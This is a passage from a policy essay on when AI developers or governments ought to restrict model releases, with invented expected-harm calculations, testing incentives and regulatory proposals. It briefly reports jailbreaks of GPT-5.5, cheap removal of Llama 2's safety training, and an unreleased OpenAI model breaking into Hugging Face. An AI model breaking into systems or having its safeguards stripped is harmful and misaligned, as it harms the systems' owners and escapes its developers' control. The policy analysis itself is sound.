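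Capability tests mainly support one argument for release, that the model is unable to cause serious harm. If the model succeeds at the dangerous tasks in a test, that argument fails and the developer has to rely on others, such as the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI's published reasons for releasing GPT-5.5 can be read as one argument of each kind. The model had not completed an attack on hardened software, and filters would block most dangerous requests. In a safety case, OpenAI would also have had to address the jailbreak AISI found and its own unverified fix.

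Writing the argument out also helps reviewers see whether the protections fail independently. Suppose a release relies on three protections, and each fails against one serious attacker in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail against one attacker in a thousand. If two of them use the same classifier and always fail together, all three fail against one in a hundred.

The method's weakness is that the developer usually writes the argument and wants it to succeed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports with independent audits, but doesn't know how to specify them so that they would be hard for a company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB-53 that is separate from its own policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

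An auditor can make gaming harder by requiring the developer to state in advance what evidence would defeat its argument. For example, the developer could claim that skilled testers will need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which testing could disprove. The auditor needs enough access to test the claim and enough authority to stop the release if it fails.

### Judgement

People who know a model well can act on a danger before anyone has a test for it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Officials may also know things about attackers that no company knows.

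*AI Vetting Asking the Right Questions*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), suggests letting companies judge whether a model needs government vetting. A company would face a penalty if it failed to submit a model that later turned out to need it. CEPA also warns officials against trying to limit how well AI performs.

Developers, however, have a stake in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He thinks people should stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

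Relying on officials' judgement also has problems. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the government's June action against Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, so the call may have been proper. But AISI's more general jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led to no similar action, and it is hard to defend a system in which the government's response depends on who calls. CEPA asks what legal authority the government would have to demand changes, how a company could dispute a finding, and whether it could ignore one.

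Judgement can't be eliminated, because somebody has to choose the threshold or accept the safety case, but the people who judge can be held accountable for mistakes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Such liability gives developers a reason to judge carefully, though a weaker one when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough without regulation.

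### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that restricting a model costs society 1 unit in lost benefits and misuse would cost 20. Test scores suggest a 10% chance of misuse on that scale if the developer releases the model without safeguards, and restricting it would prevent the misuse entirely. The developer should restrict the model if:

chance of misuse × harm × share that safeguards fail to stop > cost of restriction

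Without safeguards, the expected harm is 0.10 × 20 = 2. That is more than the loss from restricting the model, so the developer should restrict it. If safeguards stop 80% of the harm, the expected harm falls to 0.4 and the developer should release the model, even though its score is the same.

Two careful developers can also disagree when their safeguards are equally good. Suppose a second developer already sells an older model that meets most of its customers' needs, and can reach most defenders through a partner programme. The loss from restricting its new model is then only 0.3, which is less than the expected harm of 0.4 from releasing it, so the second developer should hold the model back.

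| Invented case | Expected harm that restriction prevents | Cost of restriction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 | 1 | Restrict |
| Safeguards stop 80% | 0.4 | 1 | Release |
| Same safeguards, good substitutes for users | 0.4 | 0.3 | Restrict |
| No safeguards, but 90% of the misuse would happen anyway | 0.2 | 1 | Release |

The example also shows that a fixed score threshold could be right for a model both with and without safeguards only by coincidence. If restricting the model causes a loss of 1 and there are no safeguards, the developer should restrict it once the chance of misuse exceeds 5%. With safeguards that stop 80% of the harm, that limit rises to 25%.

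Real developers can't do this calculation precisely, because nobody knows how to turn a hacking score into a probability of disaster. A tenfold error would reverse the first decision. The loss from restricting a model is also uncertain. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss to society may be larger or smaller than that. Still, writing down rough estimates would at least show whether two developers disagreed about the danger, the safeguards or the loss from waiting.

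### When a comparable model is already public

The last row of the table illustrates the marginal-risk argument. If nine-tenths of the misuse would happen anyway with another model, restricting the new one prevents only a tenth of the harm.

The other model has to be comparably useful to an attacker, though. A model behind working filters may have the same test score but be of little use to a criminal. The developer or a government can also withdraw a hosted model later, as happened to Fable 5, but cannot withdraw an open-weight one. Khawam (2026) stresses this difference in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

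Removing an open model's safeguards can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. An open-weight model with a high hacking score therefore weakens the case for restricting a new model much more than a filtered rival with a similar score does.

The argument also omits that ordinary users lose less from a restriction when they can switch to a comparable model already on sale, though the developer still loses sales. A company that counts the smaller harm from release but not the smaller loss to users from restriction will release too readily.

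Critics object that each release then becomes the excuse for the next. Suppose two developers reach the same ability in the same month. If both hold back, users lose 1 unit of benefit. If either releases, misuse does 2 units of harm, so society is better off if both hold back. But once one has released, the other would prevent only 0.2 units of harm by waiting, and it would lose customers. It releases too, so the least careful company has in effect decided for both.

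The objection is sound in that situation. The marginal-risk argument can still be right about the second developer, which can't prevent much harm on its own. But some developer has to decide first, without being able to point to a rival's model, and a common rule could achieve more than separate ones. Comparing each model only with the latest rival can also hide a gradual rise in danger. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses in biology, makes such a rise easier to see.

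Supporters of restriction also reply that defenders gain from even a short delay. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model will arrive in four months, and restricting the new model until then causes a loss of a third of a unit. If defenders fix half of the relevant flaws in that time, and harm falls in proportion, expected harm drops from 2 units to 1, so the delay is well worthwhile. If they fix only 14%, they prevent 0.28 units of harm, slightly less than the loss from the delay.

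The 14% figure is the actual share of serious open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched by late May, although many of those reports were recent. Mozilla did far better at patching. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders can repair software, and a developer that restricts a model to give them time has a reason to help pay for the repairs.

### Equal scores, unequal treatment

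Treating models with equal scores differently is justified when something other than the score changes the expected harm or the benefits lost by restricting a model. Better safeguards are a valid reason, and so is the release of an open-weight rival between the two decisions, but a company's good relations with officials are not.

A simple test for arbitrary treatment is whether the decision-maker would decide differently if the companies' names were swapped in the stated reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI could both pass this test in April while making opposite decisions, because each applied its own standard to its own safeguards. The decisions were inconsistent from the public's point of view, but neither company treated a rival unfairly.

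A government that decides for everyone has less justification for treating models with similar scores differently. A difference in capability may justify treating Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5. But American officials have not explained why they asked OpenAI to hold back the cheap Luna model in June and then reportedly exempted lower-cost models in August.

Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) argues that the process seemed informal that summer, with no published criteria or timelines and no clear legal basis. Publishing reasons would make arbitrary decisions easier to detect. If the Commerce Department had said in June how serious a bypass must be to justify suspending a model, OpenAI could have worked out whether GPT-5.5 was at risk, and Anthropic could have asked why GPT-5.5 was still on sale.

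A useful public notice of a restriction would state which version officials or developers tested, what safeguards they assumed, what alternatives they thought attackers had, and what evidence would end the restriction. Once they had published their reasons, they would have to use the same ones next time or explain why not. Publication would not make the decisions correct, and they could still give respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds.

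### The incentive to test weakly

If high scores bring restrictions, a developer has a reason to avoid high scores. Suppose the developer in the worked example bears all of the loss from a restriction but only a tenth of the harm from misuse. Without safeguards, its expected loss is 0.2 from a release and 1 from a restriction. It would therefore gain from a test that missed the dangerous ability, even though society would lose.

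A developer can get a result below the threshold without fraud, by running the test fewer times. Suppose a model completes a dangerous attack in one run out of five on average, and a single success puts it over the threshold. The chance of seeing no success is 51% with three runs and about 1% with twenty. The developer can defend running only three as a sensible way to save money.

Treating doubtful results as over the threshold gives developers a reason to test more instead of relying on a weak test. Suppose a developer must show, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate is below 15%. If the model fails all of three runs, the developer can show only that the rate is below 63%, so the model stays restricted. If it fails all of twenty runs, the developer can show that the rate is below 14%, which meets the requirement.

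That solves the problem of too few runs, but not the problem of poor tools or small token budgets. Outside testers have less reason to skimp on tools and tokens, provided the developer doesn't choose the testers, pay them and limit what they can publish.

Developers can also change the threshold instead of the test. xAI's final framework left out the specific thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. Developers also have some incentive to report high scores, because an alarming result advertises a powerful model. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a friendly article about Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, quotes him accusing Anthropic of making "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". A developer's interest in publicity is another reason to have outsiders repeat its tests.

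Mowshowitz thinks the greater problem is that developers don't have to act on a bad result. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers. But the more that depends on a test, the more a developer gains by weakening it, so tests with real consequences need the most independent testers.

### Dangers before release

A rule about releases can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so no decision about public access would have prevented the break-in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, though no published calculation supports this forecast.

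Developers also use unreleased models to write software and do AI research, and thieves may steal the weights. Amos Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center) that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Restricting a release may increase the risk from internal use if the company keeps its most capable model for its own work, with less outside scrutiny.

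Release still matters for misuse because it expands access from a few thousand employees to millions of strangers. It is also a clear event that outsiders can see, whereas internal use usually grows gradually. A developer therefore needs separate checks for internal use and for release, with different tests. Before wide internal use, it most needs to know whether the model stays within its instructions and whether the weights are secure against theft. It needs to know whether strangers can get past the safeguards before it releases the model.

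People other than the developer make some of the dangerous choices. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack at different stages of a model's life. For example, the operators of a website that hosts altered copies of an open-weight model make decisions that no test by the original developer can control.

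### Proposals for pauses, embedded evaluators and tiers

Amodei called for compulsory testing on June 10. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In the accompanying essay, Amodei worried that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. Two days after the Axios report, the government used its existing powers against Anthropic's models, without the kind of testing law he wanted.

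His November plan has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Common Dreams reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and that the government could block models that failed safety tests.

Johnson reports that Amodei suggested CAISSI, the American testing centre, could decide when to pause training. One public body would then apply the same standard to every developer, so developers could no longer justify each release by pointing to the previous one. But Congress would have to make the centre larger and more independent before companies or the public could rely on its decisions.

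The speed limit would be a waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days between completing a new frontier model and using it to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version that exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as making models more capable.

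Embedded evaluators could check where that line falls. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents and verify that the company kept its promises. This would help expose weak testing, since an evaluator inside the company can see which tests the company ran and which it left out.

According to Mowshowitz, evaluations already fall short of their promise because AI companies give evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who find a problem also can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives them that power.

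Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, would regulate who may use a model. They propose three tiers:

- models for learning, with deliberately limited abilities and open to everyone;
- models for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises;
- frontier models, available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use.

An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. Dangerous-capability tests would carry the most weight in deciding between the upper two tiers. A developer could not get a lower tier by declaring a harmless purpose, and the body could put a model with unproven safety in a higher tier until the evidence arrived.

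Two models with equal scores would usually land in the same tier, so the plan would be more consistent than letting each company choose, and also far stricter. Taken literally, it would have limited GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra to vetted organisations, because all three were at or near the frontier when they came out. Good safeguards could widen access within a tier but could not move a frontier model out of the top tier. In the worked example, the plan would restrict the model even after safeguards had cut the expected harm to 0.4.

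### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Sacks expects compulsory approval to cause long queues. In August he attacked a proposal modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, as a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He argued that the agencies that approve medicines and aircraft take years, that China would win, and that the largest companies would come to control the regulator.

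The delays in 2026 were much shorter than that. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. But officials had only a handful of models to deal with and no formal procedure to follow, so a permanent licensing system could well be slower. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one wait of 60 to 90 days slowed American progress by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because other research would continue during the wait.

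Restriction can also make defence worse. A hospital or small software project that isn't on the list of partners can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems, while a state attacker may have a model that is nearly as good. In the worked example without safeguards, release becomes the better choice if wide access lets defenders prevent more than 1 additional unit of harm. Nobody has measured this benefit well. Verified access for defenders keeps part of it, and more if small organisations can pass the checks as easily as large ones.

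Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears what officials might do with the power to switch off AI. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning those officials. He also thinks that firms that can afford many lawyers would write the rules for frontier companies and shut newcomers out. Limiting the rules to the largest developers would spare a start-up at first, but it would face them just as it began to compete.

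Letting companies decide also concentrates power, because a few executives then choose who gets the most capable tools. Congress could limit both dangers by having one body test models and another decide whether to block their release, allowing appeals to a court, and making every restriction expire unless the government renews it with published reasons. A short expiry date would make sense because an open-weight model released a few months later may offer similar capabilities, leaving the restriction with little effect.
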